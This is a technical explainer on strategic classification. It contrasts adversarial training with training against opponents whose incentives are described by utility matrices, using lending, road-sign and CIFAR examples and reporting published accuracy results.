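If the applicants in the lending example wanted to be classified correctly, any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would give an error of zero, because every applicant on the wrong side would be close enough to cross it. The same thresholds all give an error of 0.4 against a hostile opponent with the same budget.

Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned when some classifier does at least as well on manipulated inputs as the best classifier does on the originals. Incentives may not be aligned even when users want the right answer, because users may be mistaken about what it is. In one of their models, each user acts on a noisy guess of their own true class, so some users put effort into getting the wrong classification.

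### Utility matrices for many classes

A single number for each person is enough to describe what an opponent wants when there are two classes. With more classes, the defender needs the full utility matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class.

If the opponent can change the input freely within a fixed budget, only the order of the entries in each row matters. The true class of an input is fixed, so the opponent compares the entries in one row and picks the highest one it can reach. Adding 5 to every entry in a row, or doubling them all, doesn't change its choice. The defender has to know which answers the opponent prefers, but not by how much. When changing the input lowers the opponent's utility, as in the spam game, the size of the differences matters too.

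Ehrenberg and colleagues study several families of utility matrices, which can be illustrated with four road signs. Suppose a car slows to 20 km/h when it sees a "children crossing" sign and to 40 km/h for a "sharp bend" sign, and drives at the posted limit when it sees a speed limit of 60 or 100. The rows and columns below follow the order children, bend, 60, 100. The two warning signs are triangular and the two speed limit signs are round.

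An opponent who wants any error has a 1 everywhere except on the diagonal:

$$U_{\text{any}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&1\\1&0&1&1\\1&1&0&1\\1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Other opponents have $k$ target classes for each true class. A saboteur with $k=1$ might want the car to read every other sign as a limit of 100, and to read a limit of 100 as "children crossing", so that it brakes suddenly on a fast road:

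$$U_{\text{one target}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A "semantic" opponent wants errors within a category of similar classes, and an "anti-semantic" one wants errors that cross from one category to another. For traffic signs, Ehrenberg and colleagues define the categories by shape:

$$U_{\text{semantic}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad U_{\text{anti-semantic}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

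These two matrices add up to the any-error matrix, since every error either stays within a category or leaves it.

The last family has a preference order over the classes. Someone who wants cars to go faster would rank the signs by the speed they produce. If each step up the ranking is worth 1, the matrix is

$$U_{\text{order}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2&3\\-1&0&1&2\\-2&-1&0&1\\-3&-2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

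Opponents with different utilities can respond differently to the same picture, budget and classifier. For example, the classifier might read a "children crossing" sign correctly, while changes within the budget could make it output "bend" or "60", but not "100". The any-error opponent gains equally from "bend" and "60". The saboteur gains only from "100", so it has no reason to change the picture. The semantic opponent chooses "bend", and the anti-semantic opponent chooses "60". The opponent who wants cars to go faster also chooses "60", because its utility is 2 for "60" and 1 for "bend".

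The number of positive entries is the number of kinds of error the defender has to guard against. In the four-sign example, there are 12 for the any-error opponent, 8 for the anti-semantic one, 6 for the one with a preference order, and 4 each for the semantic opponent and the saboteur. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so 42 of its 90 possible errors stay within a category and 48 cross categories.

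These counts are a poor guide to how hard the defence will be. Classes in the same category tend to look alike, so a small change is more likely to turn a cat into a dog than into a ship. A semantic opponent wants fewer kinds of error than an anti-semantic one, but those errors are easier to cause.

### Why preference orders are different

In the any-error, semantic and anti-semantic matrices, an opponent who gains from an error also gains from the reverse error. For example, an opponent who gains when the classifier takes "children" for "bend" also gains when it takes "bend" for "children". Under a preference order, the opponent gains from at most one of the two errors.

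The defender has more options when attacks between two classes run only one way, because it can move the boundary towards the preferred class, as the lender does by raising the threshold. When attacks run both ways, moving the boundary away from one class exposes the other, as happens to the lender who faces a hostile opponent. The lending example is a preference order with two classes, in which everyone ranks acceptance above rejection.

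An opponent with a preference order can also correct the classifier's errors, as Ehrenberg and colleagues note. Suppose the classifier mistakes a 60 speed-limit sign for a "bend" sign, and changes within the budget can turn the answer into "60" but not "100". An opponent who wants cars to go faster gets a utility of $-1$ from the current answer and 0 from the correct one, so its best response is to correct the error. Similarly, the seller of a top-grade product has an incentive to alter the listing if the marketplace grades it too low.

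This depends on details of the matrix that are easy to overlook. If we simplify the preference order by writing 1 for every class above the true one and 0 for everything else, the opponent still gains from causing the same errors as before. But when the true sign is a 60, "bend" and "60" are now both worth 0 to the opponent, so it no longer has a reason to correct the mistake.

In the lending example, the same simplification destroys the perfect solution. With rejection in the first row and column, the two versions of the matrix are

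$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the matrix on the left, truly positive applicants lose something when the lender rejects them, so they move up to 0.7 and the error is zero. In the matrix on the right, they lose nothing when rejected, so they stay where they are and the lender wrongly rejects a fifth of all applicants.

No other classifier does better in that case. An applicant at 0.4 can move to 0.6, where a truly positive applicant stays. If the classifier accepts a score of 0.6, it wrongly accepts the first applicant, and if it rejects that score, it wrongly rejects the second. The same holds for every pair of scores $x$ and $x+0.2$ with $x$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so the error is at least 0.2.

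To find the best classifier, the defender therefore has to know both which errors dishonest people want and whether honest people will make an effort to be classified correctly. Loan applicants probably will, but the owner of a harmless program may not even know that a malware detector has flagged it.

### The attacker's gain and the defender's loss

A utility matrix resembles a cost matrix, which records how much each error hurts the defender. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a cost matrix to decide which errors a classifier should resist. Its simplest example is malware detection, where mistaking a malicious program for a harmless one does more damage than the reverse. Training adds a penalty for each change of class that an attacker might cause, weighted by its entry in the matrix, so a change with a zero entry adds no penalty.

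Like strategic training, this method aims to avoid protecting against errors that don't matter. But its matrix records how much each error costs the defender, not how much the opponent gains from it. An opponent who tried to maximise the defender's costs would still be playing a zero-sum game, in which some errors count for more than others.

Researchers often treat an error's harm to the defender and its value to the attacker as the same thing. Zhang and Evans define cost as potential harm to whoever deploys the model, but they justify their approach partly by arguing that only certain errors are valuable to an attacker. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also defines its cost matrix as potential harm, then interprets a zero as a sign that attackers have no significant incentive to cause that error.

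Inferring the attacker's goals from the defender's losses does little damage for malware, because the error that hurts the defender most is also the one the attacker wants. In spam filtering, the most harmful error is blocking legitimate mail, which gained the spammer nothing in the payoffs that Dalvi and colleagues used. A defender who made the same inference there would expect attacks on legitimate mail.

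The mismatch can also arise among the errors that an attacker might cause. Suppose a car misreads a "children crossing" sign, and the harm is 1 if it sees a bend sign, 5 if it sees a speed limit of 60, and 20 if it sees a limit of 100. An attacker who fears detection may choose "bend". A classifier trained on the harm matrix would lose some clean accuracy to defend most strongly against "100", and would defend least against the error this attacker wants.

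A harmful error deserves attention even when nobody wants to cause it. If a diagnostic system mistakes a cancerous growth for a harmless one, the result may be fatal, although in most cases no opponent stands to gain. The remedy is to give this error more weight in ordinary training, so that the system makes it less often on the scans it normally receives. Defending against someone who alters scans to cause the error is a separate measure with its own drawbacks.

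A defender can use both matrices at once. If $C(y,y')$ is the harm to the defender from answering $y'$ when the true class is $y$, the objective becomes

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,C(y,f(x^*))\,\big]$$

where $x^*$ is still the opponent's best response according to $u$. The utility determines which manipulated inputs the classifier will face, and the harm determines how much each mistake on them counts. With the 0-1 loss, $C$ is 1 for every error, which treats all mistakes as equally bad for the defender even if the opponent strongly prefers some of them.

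Both matrices are hard to test on standard image collections. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have no obvious costs that correspond to a real security problem, so they designed their own. Utility matrices for such data are just as artificial, since no one profits when these images are misclassified. In a real application, the defender can estimate $C$ from the damage done by past mistakes, but usually has to guess $u$ because it has no similar record of the opponent's gains.

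## Training against a set of possible incentives

A defender who has to guess the opponent's utility does not have to rely on a single guess. Ehrenberg and colleagues let the defender list every utility matrix that seems possible and train the classifier against the most damaging one. This list is the incentive set, $\mathcal{U}$. The objective is

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u)\big)\big],\qquad \delta_u\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

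Here $\delta_u$ is the best response of an opponent with utility $u$, meaning the change within the budget that produces the answer this opponent values most. The maximum is the highest average loss that any utility in the set leads to.

In adversarial training, the maximum is inside the expectation, so the opponent can pursue a different error on every input. Here the maximum over $u$ is outside, so the classifier faces one opponent with fixed preferences on every input. Suppose that, out of 100 dog pictures, small changes could get 30 classified as cats, 20 others as horses and 5 others as deer. An opponent who wants any error can cause 55 errors, but one who wants all dogs classified as one particular animal can cause at most 30, even if the defender doesn't know which animal it is.

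The lending example shows the benefit of training against a set of possible incentives. Scores lie between 0 and 1, applicants at 0.5 or above will repay, and a score can shift by up to 0.2. Suppose the lender is sure that exactly one of two things is happening, but not which. Either unqualified applicants are raising their own scores while qualified ones do nothing to change theirs, or a rival bank is lowering the scores of qualified applicants so that it can lend to them instead.

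| Threshold | Error if applicants raise scores | Error if the rival lowers scores | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The lender should choose 0.5. No classifier has a better worst case, because unqualified applicants alone can always force an error of 0.2. If both were happening, any classifier would have an error of at least 0.4, so knowing that only one is happening halves the lender's unavoidable error.

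*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) applies the same idea to costs. The defender does not know how much it costs people to change their features, and must commit to one classifier without a trial run. The paper proves that for a broad class of cost functions, even a small error in the assumed cost can make the classifier practically useless in the worst case. It therefore minimises the worst error over a set of possible costs, using algorithms whose distance from the best solution shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

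### Between ordinary and adversarial training

With the 0-1 loss, adversarial training and ordinary training are the two extremes of this objective. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every possible utility, it contains the any-error matrix. An opponent with that matrix causes an error on every input where the budget allows one. No opponent with the same budget can cause more errors, so the maximum over $\mathcal{U}$ equals the adversarial error.

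If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the zero matrix, the opponent gains nothing from any answer. If it then leaves the inputs unchanged, $\delta_u=0$ and the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

For the sets in between, suppose that every matrix has zeros on its diagonal and no negative entries, and that an opponent with nothing to gain does nothing. The classifier then makes an error in exactly two cases:

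- It gets the original input wrong. The opponent may swap this wrong answer for one it values more, but it has no reason to produce the right answer, which is worth 0.
- It gets the original input right, but some change within the budget produces a target class, meaning a wrong class that the opponent gains from.

The first case covers all the errors on clean inputs, and the two cases together never include more than the adversarial errors. So for every classifier $f$,

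$$\text{clean error}(f)\ \leq\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \text{strategic error}_u(f)\ \leq\ \text{adversarial error}(f)$$

Adding matrices to $\mathcal{U}$ can only raise the middle term. The same order holds for the lowest values that training could reach, because the classifier with the lowest adversarial error has a strategic error no higher than its adversarial error, and the classifier with the lowest strategic error has a strategic error at least as low.

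For clean accuracy, this ordering guarantees only that the best strategic classifier's is at least as high as the *adversarial* accuracy of any other classifier. If an adversarially trained model has a clean accuracy of 85% and an adversarial accuracy of 44%, the best strategic classifier is guaranteed a clean accuracy of only 44%. Experiments are needed to determine whether strategic training beats 85%.

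The right-hand inequality holds for any opponent who stays within the budget, but the left-hand one depends on the conditions above. It fails for the lender with a threshold of 0.7, whose clean error of 0.2 falls to zero when qualified applicants make the effort to correct the lender's mistakes. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, point out that when no available classifier fits the original data perfectly, even the highest possible clean accuracy can be lower than the highest possible strategic accuracy.

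### What an indifferent opponent does

An opponent often has several equally good options. In the road-sign example, a saboteur who wants "100" but can't reach it is indifferent among "children crossing", "bend" and "60". The derivation above assumed that the saboteur leaves the sign alone in such cases.

When the follower in a two-level game has several equally good responses, the optimistic assumption is that it picks the one best for the leader, and the pessimistic assumption is that it picks the one worst for the leader. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, argue for the pessimistic assumption when attackers respond to a finished classifier. Brückner and Scheffer's earlier game needed neither assumption, because a penalty on the squared size of each change left the sender with exactly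 one best response. Benfield and colleagues do not require a unique best response, and they report more accurate predictions than the older method on later spam emails and fake reviews.

Those results are weak evidence about tie-breaking. The new method also changes how it represents the text and how the attacker generates messages, so the improvement may have other causes. The ties that Benfield and colleagues prove to exist are harmless, because the two tied settings of the attacker's parameters generate the same message.

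The pessimistic assumption can remove the whole advantage of strategic training over adversarial training. This happens whenever the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and no negative entries. If the opponent can reach a target class, it causes an error. If it can reach only wrong classes worth 0, it is indifferent between those and the right answer, so under the pessimistic assumption it also causes an error. The strategic error therefore equals the adversarial error, and even the zero matrix, which was supposed to give ordinary training, gives adversarial training.

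If only a share $q$ of indifferent opponents cause harm, the advantage shrinks in proportion:

$$\text{error}=(1-q)\times\text{strategic error}+q\times\text{adversarial error}$$

A full preference order avoids the problem because every wrong answer is either better or worse for the opponent than the right one. A seller of a grade-two product loses if the classifier assigns it grade one, so they won't cause that error under either assumption.

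Assuming that indifferent opponents do nothing is reasonable if changing an input takes any effort, because that effort breaks the tie. The assumption is less reasonable for an attacker who can't check the result in advance and submits the altered input in the hope that it works. The opponents in the experiments by Ehrenberg and colleagues behave this way, so the classifier receives the altered image even when the attack fails to produce a target class.

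A failed attack can cause an error the opponent did not want, or accidentally correct an error the classifier would otherwise have made. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes, Ehrenberg and colleagues report strategic accuracies above clean accuracy, which would be impossible if opponents with nothing to gain left the images alone. They also tested opponents who fall back on an ordinary adversarial attack when they can't get what they want.

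### When one matrix can stand for many

Where possible, Ehrenberg and colleagues train against a single dominating matrix $u^*$, whose entries are at least as large as the corresponding entries of every other matrix in the incentive set. They then don't need a separate attack for each matrix, even when the set is large.

Suppose again that all the matrices have zeros on the diagonal. Wherever any $u$ in the set has a positive entry, $u^*$ has one too. If an opponent with utility $u$ can reach one of its target classes, an opponent with utility $u^*$ can also reach a target class and will cause an error, though perhaps a different one. So the error rate under $u^*$ is at least as high as under any $u$ in the set. If one possible opponent wants dogs classified as cats and another wants them classified as horses, training against an opponent who would accept either protects against both.

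The zeros on the diagonal are essential. Suppose the matrices give these values when the true class is $y$:

| Utility | Right answer | Class $a$ | Gain from switching to $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^*$ | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| $u$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No entry of $u$ is larger than the corresponding entry of $u^*$. But an opponent with utility $u^*$ prefers the right answer and won't attack, while one with utility $u$ will switch the answer to $a$ whenever it can. A defender who trained against $u^*$ would leave the classifier unprotected against $u$. The opponent's behaviour depends on what it gains relative to the right answer, so before comparing matrices, the defender should subtract the diagonal entry from each row, which doesn't change any opponent's choices.

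A dominating matrix is safe, but it may describe an opponent who isn't in the set and is worse than any who are. For the lender who faces either unqualified applicants or a rival bank, the two matrices and the smallest matrix that dominates both are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The last one is the hostile opponent, against whom every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 has an error of 0.4. A lender who trained against it would have no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.7, and would not benefit from knowing that it faces only one of the two. The same happens to a defender who expects either a semantic opponent or an anti-semantic one. Their matrices add up to the any-error matrix, so training against the dominating matrix is the same as adversarial training.

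### Solving each row separately

Another shortcut still computes the worst case exactly. Suppose the defender believes that the opponent has one target for each true class but does not know what those targets are. With $K$ classes, each of the $K$ rows has $K-1$ possible targets, so there are $(K-1)^K$ possible matrices. For CIFAR-10, that is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

But what happens to a dog picture depends only on the dog row of the matrix. The average loss is a sum over true classes, and the defender can find the worst target for each class on its own:

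$$\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,f(x+\delta_u))\big]=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\max_{a\neq y}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,f(x+\delta_a))\,\big|\,y\big]$$

Here $\delta_a$ is the response of an opponent who wants class $a$. The defender can find the worst of the 3.5 billion matrices by computing only nine attacks on each picture, one towards each wrong class. The defender averages the results for all dog pictures before choosing the worst target for dogs. Choosing the worst target separately for each picture would amount to adversarial training.

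Solving the rows separately works only if the set allows any row to occur with any other. Preference orders don't meet this condition, because a single ranking of the classes determines every row. If the defender knows that the opponent has some ranking, but not which one, solving the rows separately would pick, for each true class, a ranking that puts that class last. The opponent would then gain from every error, although no single ranking can put every class last.

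### The training procedure

Strategic training alternates between attacks and updates, as adversarial training does, but its attacks have a different aim. For a given utility matrix, Ehrenberg and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. For each image in the batch, look up the row for its true class and list the target classes.
2. Choose the easiest target, the one closest to becoming the classifier's answer. With probability 0.1, use a random target instead.
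3. Run projected gradient descent to raise the target's probability, with 7 steps during training and 20 during testing.
4. Update the classifier's weights to lower its loss on the altered images, using their true classes as labels.

With $a$ as the target, $\alpha$ as the step size and $\Pi$ as the operation that cuts changes back to the budget, a step of each kind of attack is

$$\text{Adversarial:}\quad \delta\leftarrow\Pi\big[\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(y,f(x+\delta))\big]$$

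$$\text{Strategic:}\quad \delta\leftarrow\Pi\big[\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(a,f(x+\delta))\big]$$

The adversarial step raises the loss for the true class, and the strategic step lowers the loss for the target. The random targets make training depend a little less on correctly predicting what the opponent will do.

The opponent would choose the most valuable target it can reach, which may not be the easiest one to reach. For example, someone who wants cars to go faster would rather have a "children crossing" sign misread as "60" than as "bend". The choice of target doesn't affect the defender's 0-1 loss, because both misreadings are errors and the opponent causes an error whenever it can reach any target. It makes some difference in practice, because it changes the altered image that the classifier trains on.

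Choosing one target in advance can also miss an attack that would have worked with another target. A more thorough search runs a separate attack towards each target and keeps the strongest, as Robey and colleagues do for all the wrong classes. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of their search gave accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks and runs for 100 steps with five restarts. On a ten-class problem, the search needs nine attacks instead of one.

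Ehrenberg and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images for ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. It took 17.5 seconds with ordinary training, 85 with adversarial training and 144 with strategic training. Seven attack steps and one update require about eight times the computation of an update alone. Eight times 17.5 seconds is 140 seconds, so the time for strategic training is consistent with a single seven-step attack per image.

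Aiming at a target instead of away from the true class should not make a step much slower, so the gap between 85 and 144 seconds probably comes from implementation details. With VGG, an older type of image network, strategic training was faster, at 61 seconds against 76.

### Best responses when changes have a cost

This procedure assigns zero cost to every change within the budget. In the standard model of strategic classification, people instead maximise $f(z)-c(x,z)$, where $c(x,z)$ is the cost of changing their features from $x$ to $z$, and they never make a change with a cost above 2.

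Gradient steps can't solve this problem directly. The answer $f(z)$ stays at $-1$ until $z$ crosses the boundary and then jumps to $+1$, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A common shortcut replaces the answer with the classifier's score, $h(z)$, which is positive for accepted inputs and changes smoothly. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) shows that with this shortcut, some people move farther than they need to, and others who could profitably cross the boundary don't.

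Both mistakes appear even with a linear classifier. If the cost of moving is half the squared distance, and the score rises by 1 for each unit moved towards acceptance, the shortcut moves everyone by one unit, wherever they start. Someone 0.1 from the boundary overshoots it by 0.9, while someone 1.5 away stops short, although reaching the boundary would cost only 1.125.

The exact formula for linear classifiers works because everyone who moves goes in the same direction. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld explain that with a curved boundary, people in different places move in different directions. The nearest accepted point may be hard to find, because a search that starts in one direction can settle on a crossing point that isn't the nearest.

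The movement also changes the shape of the region that ends up accepted. If people can move a distance $r$, an accepted disc of radius $R$ effectively has radius $R+r$. A rejected disc surrounded by acceptance shrinks to radius $R-r$, and disappears if $R$ is smaller than $r$, because everyone inside can get out. Every region that is accepted after people move must therefore have room for a disc of radius $r$. A neural network that could separate any two sets of points on unaltered data can't always separate them once people move, however large the network is. If each qualified person has unqualified people very close by on all sides, the classifier can't accept a qualified person without also accepting at least one unqualified person.

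#### Searching for the cheapest successful change

The 2025 paper computes the response by restating the problem. Instead of weighing the answer against the cost, the person looks for the lowest-cost change such that the classifier accepts the result and the cost stays below 2. This turns the jump in the answer into a constraint on the smooth score. To enforce the constraints, the method adds a penalty for each:

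$$\min_{z}\ \max_{\lambda,\mu\geq 0}\ \ c(x,z)-\lambda\,\big(h(z)-\gamma\big)+\mu\,\big(c(x,z)-2\big)$$

The small number $\gamma$ ensures that $z$ ends up clearly on the accepted side. The method takes gradient steps in $z$ that lower this expression and steps in the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that raise it. While the classifier rejects $z$, $\lambda$ grows and pushes $z$ towards acceptance. If the cost exceeds 2, $\mu$ grows and pulls $z$ back. At the end, the method returns the original features if the classifier rejects $z$ or the cost is not below 2, so an opponent who can't succeed does nothing. The search is exact when every local optimum is also a global one, but with most neural networks it may miss the lowest-cost change.

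This final check makes it possible to compare methods without knowing the true best responses. Every successful change that passes it is one that a rational person would also find worth making. The number of such changes a method finds therefore can't exceed the true number, so the method that finds more is more accurate.

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, the classifier was an ordinarily trained network of a special convex type. The shortcut found successful changes for 26.6% of people, and the new method found them for 79.8%. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) repeats the comparison on nine tabular datasets with small standard networks, and the new method found successful changes for more people on eight of them. On data about bank customers, the new method found them for 12.8% of people and the shortcut for 0.4%.

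A better response model doesn't guarantee a good classifier. In the 2025 experiments, a standard network with ordinary training classified 73.6% of the unaltered Give Me Some Credit cases correctly, but only 50.0% once people responded. Training against the new response raised accuracy after people responded to 54.3%, but lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases to 62.5%.

#### Accounting for how people follow the boundary

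The 2026 paper attributes part of the remaining weakness to the training step. When the engineer updates the weights on inputs that people have already altered, the update treats those inputs as fixed. In fact people would respond differently to the new classifier. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x^*$ for the best response, the full effect of a change in the weights on the loss has two parts:

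$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x^*}\,\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial\theta}$$

The usual update uses only the first part. This is justified in adversarial training because the opponent has already maximised the loss that the defender minimises, so a slight shift in its response has no first-order effect on that loss. A self-interested opponent maximises something else, so the second part can matter.

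In the lending example, suppose everyone wants acceptance and the lender starts with a threshold of 0.5. Applicants with scores from 0.3 to 0.5 all move up to exactly 0.5. All of them are unqualified, so the lender raises the threshold a little to exclude them, and most of them move up again. The lender repeats this until the threshold is 0.6, where the applicants who have moved up started with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so excluding the whole group no longer seems to help, and the lender stops with an error of 0.1. A different lender anticipates that if the threshold rises further, qualified applicants will move up to meet it while more of the unqualified will drop out. This lender continues to 0.7 and makes no errors.

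For neural networks, the 2026 method estimates the second part from the conditions that hold at the solution of the search for the cheapest change. The table gives strategic accuracy, in per cent, for four of the nine datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Shortcut response | New response | New response, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
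| Job changes | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile (c36) | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |

The full gradient was best or tied for best on seven of the nine datasets, though its lead was larger than the statistical uncertainty on only three. On the mobile dataset, it scored more than 21 points lower than the same response without the extra term. Training against the shortcut response gave lower strategic accuracy than ordinary training on six datasets, so training against a poor model of the opponent can be worse than not modeling the opponent at all. All these accuracies could be lower against true best responses, because the test used the successful changes that the two approximate methods found.

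These networks have only two hidden layers of 128 units each. The response search ran for 1,000 steps on each batch, though training with the full gradient used far fewer. If ResNet18 needed 1,000 attack steps per batch, one pass through the CIFAR-10 images would take almost five hours instead of 144 seconds. With many classes, the opponent also has to weigh the value of each target against the difficulty of reaching it, which may require a separate search for each target.

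## What strategic training gains and costs in accuracy

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested strategic training on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, which contains photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. They trained networks on clean images, on images altered to cause any error, and on images altered by an opponent with a stated utility, then measured each network's accuracy on clean images and under attack. In all the results below, the test opponent has the incentives that strategic training assumed, which is the most favourable case for the method.

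### A milder opponent and a better classifier

With ordinary training, ResNet18 had a clean accuracy of 93.1% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered this by 13.3 points to 79.8%, but it let the network classify 45.5% of images correctly when the opponent tried to cause any error it could.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained network against opponents who had one target class for each true class. Its accuracy against them averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, depending on the targets. Compared with its clean accuracy, the network lost between 2.5 and 20.0 points against these opponents and 34.3 points against the any-error opponent.

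The rise from 45.5% to 69.9% comes from facing a less demanding opponent, not from strategic training, because both tests use the same network. Comparing a strategically trained network's strategic accuracy with an adversarially trained network's adversarial accuracy would therefore overstate the benefit of strategic training by about 24 points.

A fair comparison tests both networks against the same opponent. In that comparison, training with knowledge of the opponent's single target for each class gave accuracy about 6 to 10 points higher than adversarial training. For opponents with many targets, the gain was about 3 points. The gain has to shrink as the number of targets grows, because an opponent with nine targets for every CIFAR-10 class benefits from any error, which is what adversarial training already assumes.

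### When the gains are large

The number of targets matters less than which classes they are. A one-target opponent on CIFAR-10 has ten targets in all, one for each true class. Each target may be in the same category as the true class (animal or vehicle), such as a dog for a cat, or in the other category, such as a truck for a cat. If the targets are random, an average of 4.7 of the ten are in the same category as their true class.

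Ehrenberg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and the number of within-category targets. Squaring this gives about 0.7, so the number of these targets accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in accuracy between opponents. The count doesn't capture differences within a category, although a cat is presumably easier to pass off as a dog than as a frog.

This correlation describes how dangerous an opponent is, not how much the defender gains by knowing the opponent's incentives. That gain depends on the errors the opponent does *not* want. If defending against those errors greatly reduces accuracy, the defender gains a lot by ignoring them.

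Suppose an opponent wants cats classified as trucks and dogs classified as ships. The opponent gains nothing if the network confuses cats with dogs, so strategic training lets the network keep using fine fur texture to tell them apart, even though faint noise can erase that texture. The network needs protection only against confusing animals with vehicles, and it can tell those apart by large features, such as legs and wheels, that faint noise doesn't remove.

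Suppose instead that the opponent wants cats classified as dogs and dogs as cats. The network again can't safely rely on fur texture, and it must make the difficult boundary between cats and dogs robust, as in adversarial training. It can ignore attacks that get cats classified as trucks, but this helps little because those attacks were already hard to carry out.

Strategic training should therefore bring large gains in accuracy when opponents want few errors and those errors are hard to cause, and it should help least against the opponents who do the most damage. This fits the general finding of Ehrenberg and colleagues that the gain depends on how the opponents' incentives relate to the structure of the task.

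### Results that go against the trend

The table shows the main comparisons, with accuracy in per cent. A semantic opponent wants errors within a category, and an anti-semantic one wants errors that cross categories.

| Data and network | Training | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Ordinary | Clean images | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Adversarial | Clean images | 79.8 |
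| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Adversarial | Any-error opponent | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Adversarial | One-target opponents (average) | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Strategic, semantic | Clean images | 78.9 |
| GTSRB, VGG | Ordinary | Any-error opponent | 15.4 |
| GTSRB, VGG | Ordinary | Targeted opponent | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | Adversarial | Anti-semantic opponent | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | Strategic, anti-semantic | Anti-semantic opponent | 20.2 |
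| CIFAR-100 | Strategic, one target | Clean images | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Strategic, one target | The same one-target opponent | 76.4 |

For ResNet18 and a semantic opponent on CIFAR-10, strategic training gave a clean accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 79.8% for adversarial training. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

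The theory doesn't rule out a drop in clean accuracy, because its guarantee covers only strategic error. A semantic opponent also wants the errors that are easiest to cause, so ignoring the other errors makes the network's task only slightly easier. The attack aimed at a chosen class may also be more effective than the any-error attack, as it was on the ordinary VGG in the table, and the network would then have trained on harder examples.

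Raff and colleagues showed that even a small loss on clean images matters when attacks are rare, because it affects every input that isn't an attack. If strategic training loses 0.9 points on clean images and 10% of inputs are attacks, it must gain more than 8.1 points on attacked images to be the better choice. If only 1% of inputs are attacks, it must gain more than 89 points, which is impossible for a network that already classifies more than 11% of attacked images correctly.

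The other exception is VGG on CIFAR-100 with an anti-semantic opponent. Strategic training had a strategic accuracy of 20.2%, compared with 20.5% for adversarial training, a difference well within statistical noise. Strategic training should have done well here, because the opponent has no interest in the errors that are easiest to cause.

The number of classes is a likely explanation. The standard categories of CIFAR-100 are 20 groups of five classes, so an anti-semantic opponent gains from 95 of the 99 possible wrong answers for each picture, or 96%. On CIFAR-10, which has two large categories, the figure is 53%. On CIFAR-100, a defender therefore learns much less from knowing that an opponent is anti-semantic, a difference that is not apparent from the description of the opponent's goal.

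### Accuracy under attack above clean accuracy

In the last two rows of the table, the attack surprisingly appears to have improved the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with one known target for each class, the network classified 53.9% of clean images correctly and 76.4% of attacked ones.

The network misclassified 46.1% of the clean test images. If the opponent left an image alone whenever it couldn't obtain its target class, accuracy under attack could be at most 53.9%. But at least 22.5% of all test images must have gone from wrong to right during the attack, so the attack corrected at least 49% of the network's mistakes. That is far too many to be an accidental effect of noise in a task with 100 classes.

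Part of the explanation is that the opponents in these experiments submit even failed attacks, though a failed attack need not improve the answer. The rest is probably that the opponent uses the true class to look up its target, so the alteration reveals the true class. This is an inference from the attack's design and the numbers above.

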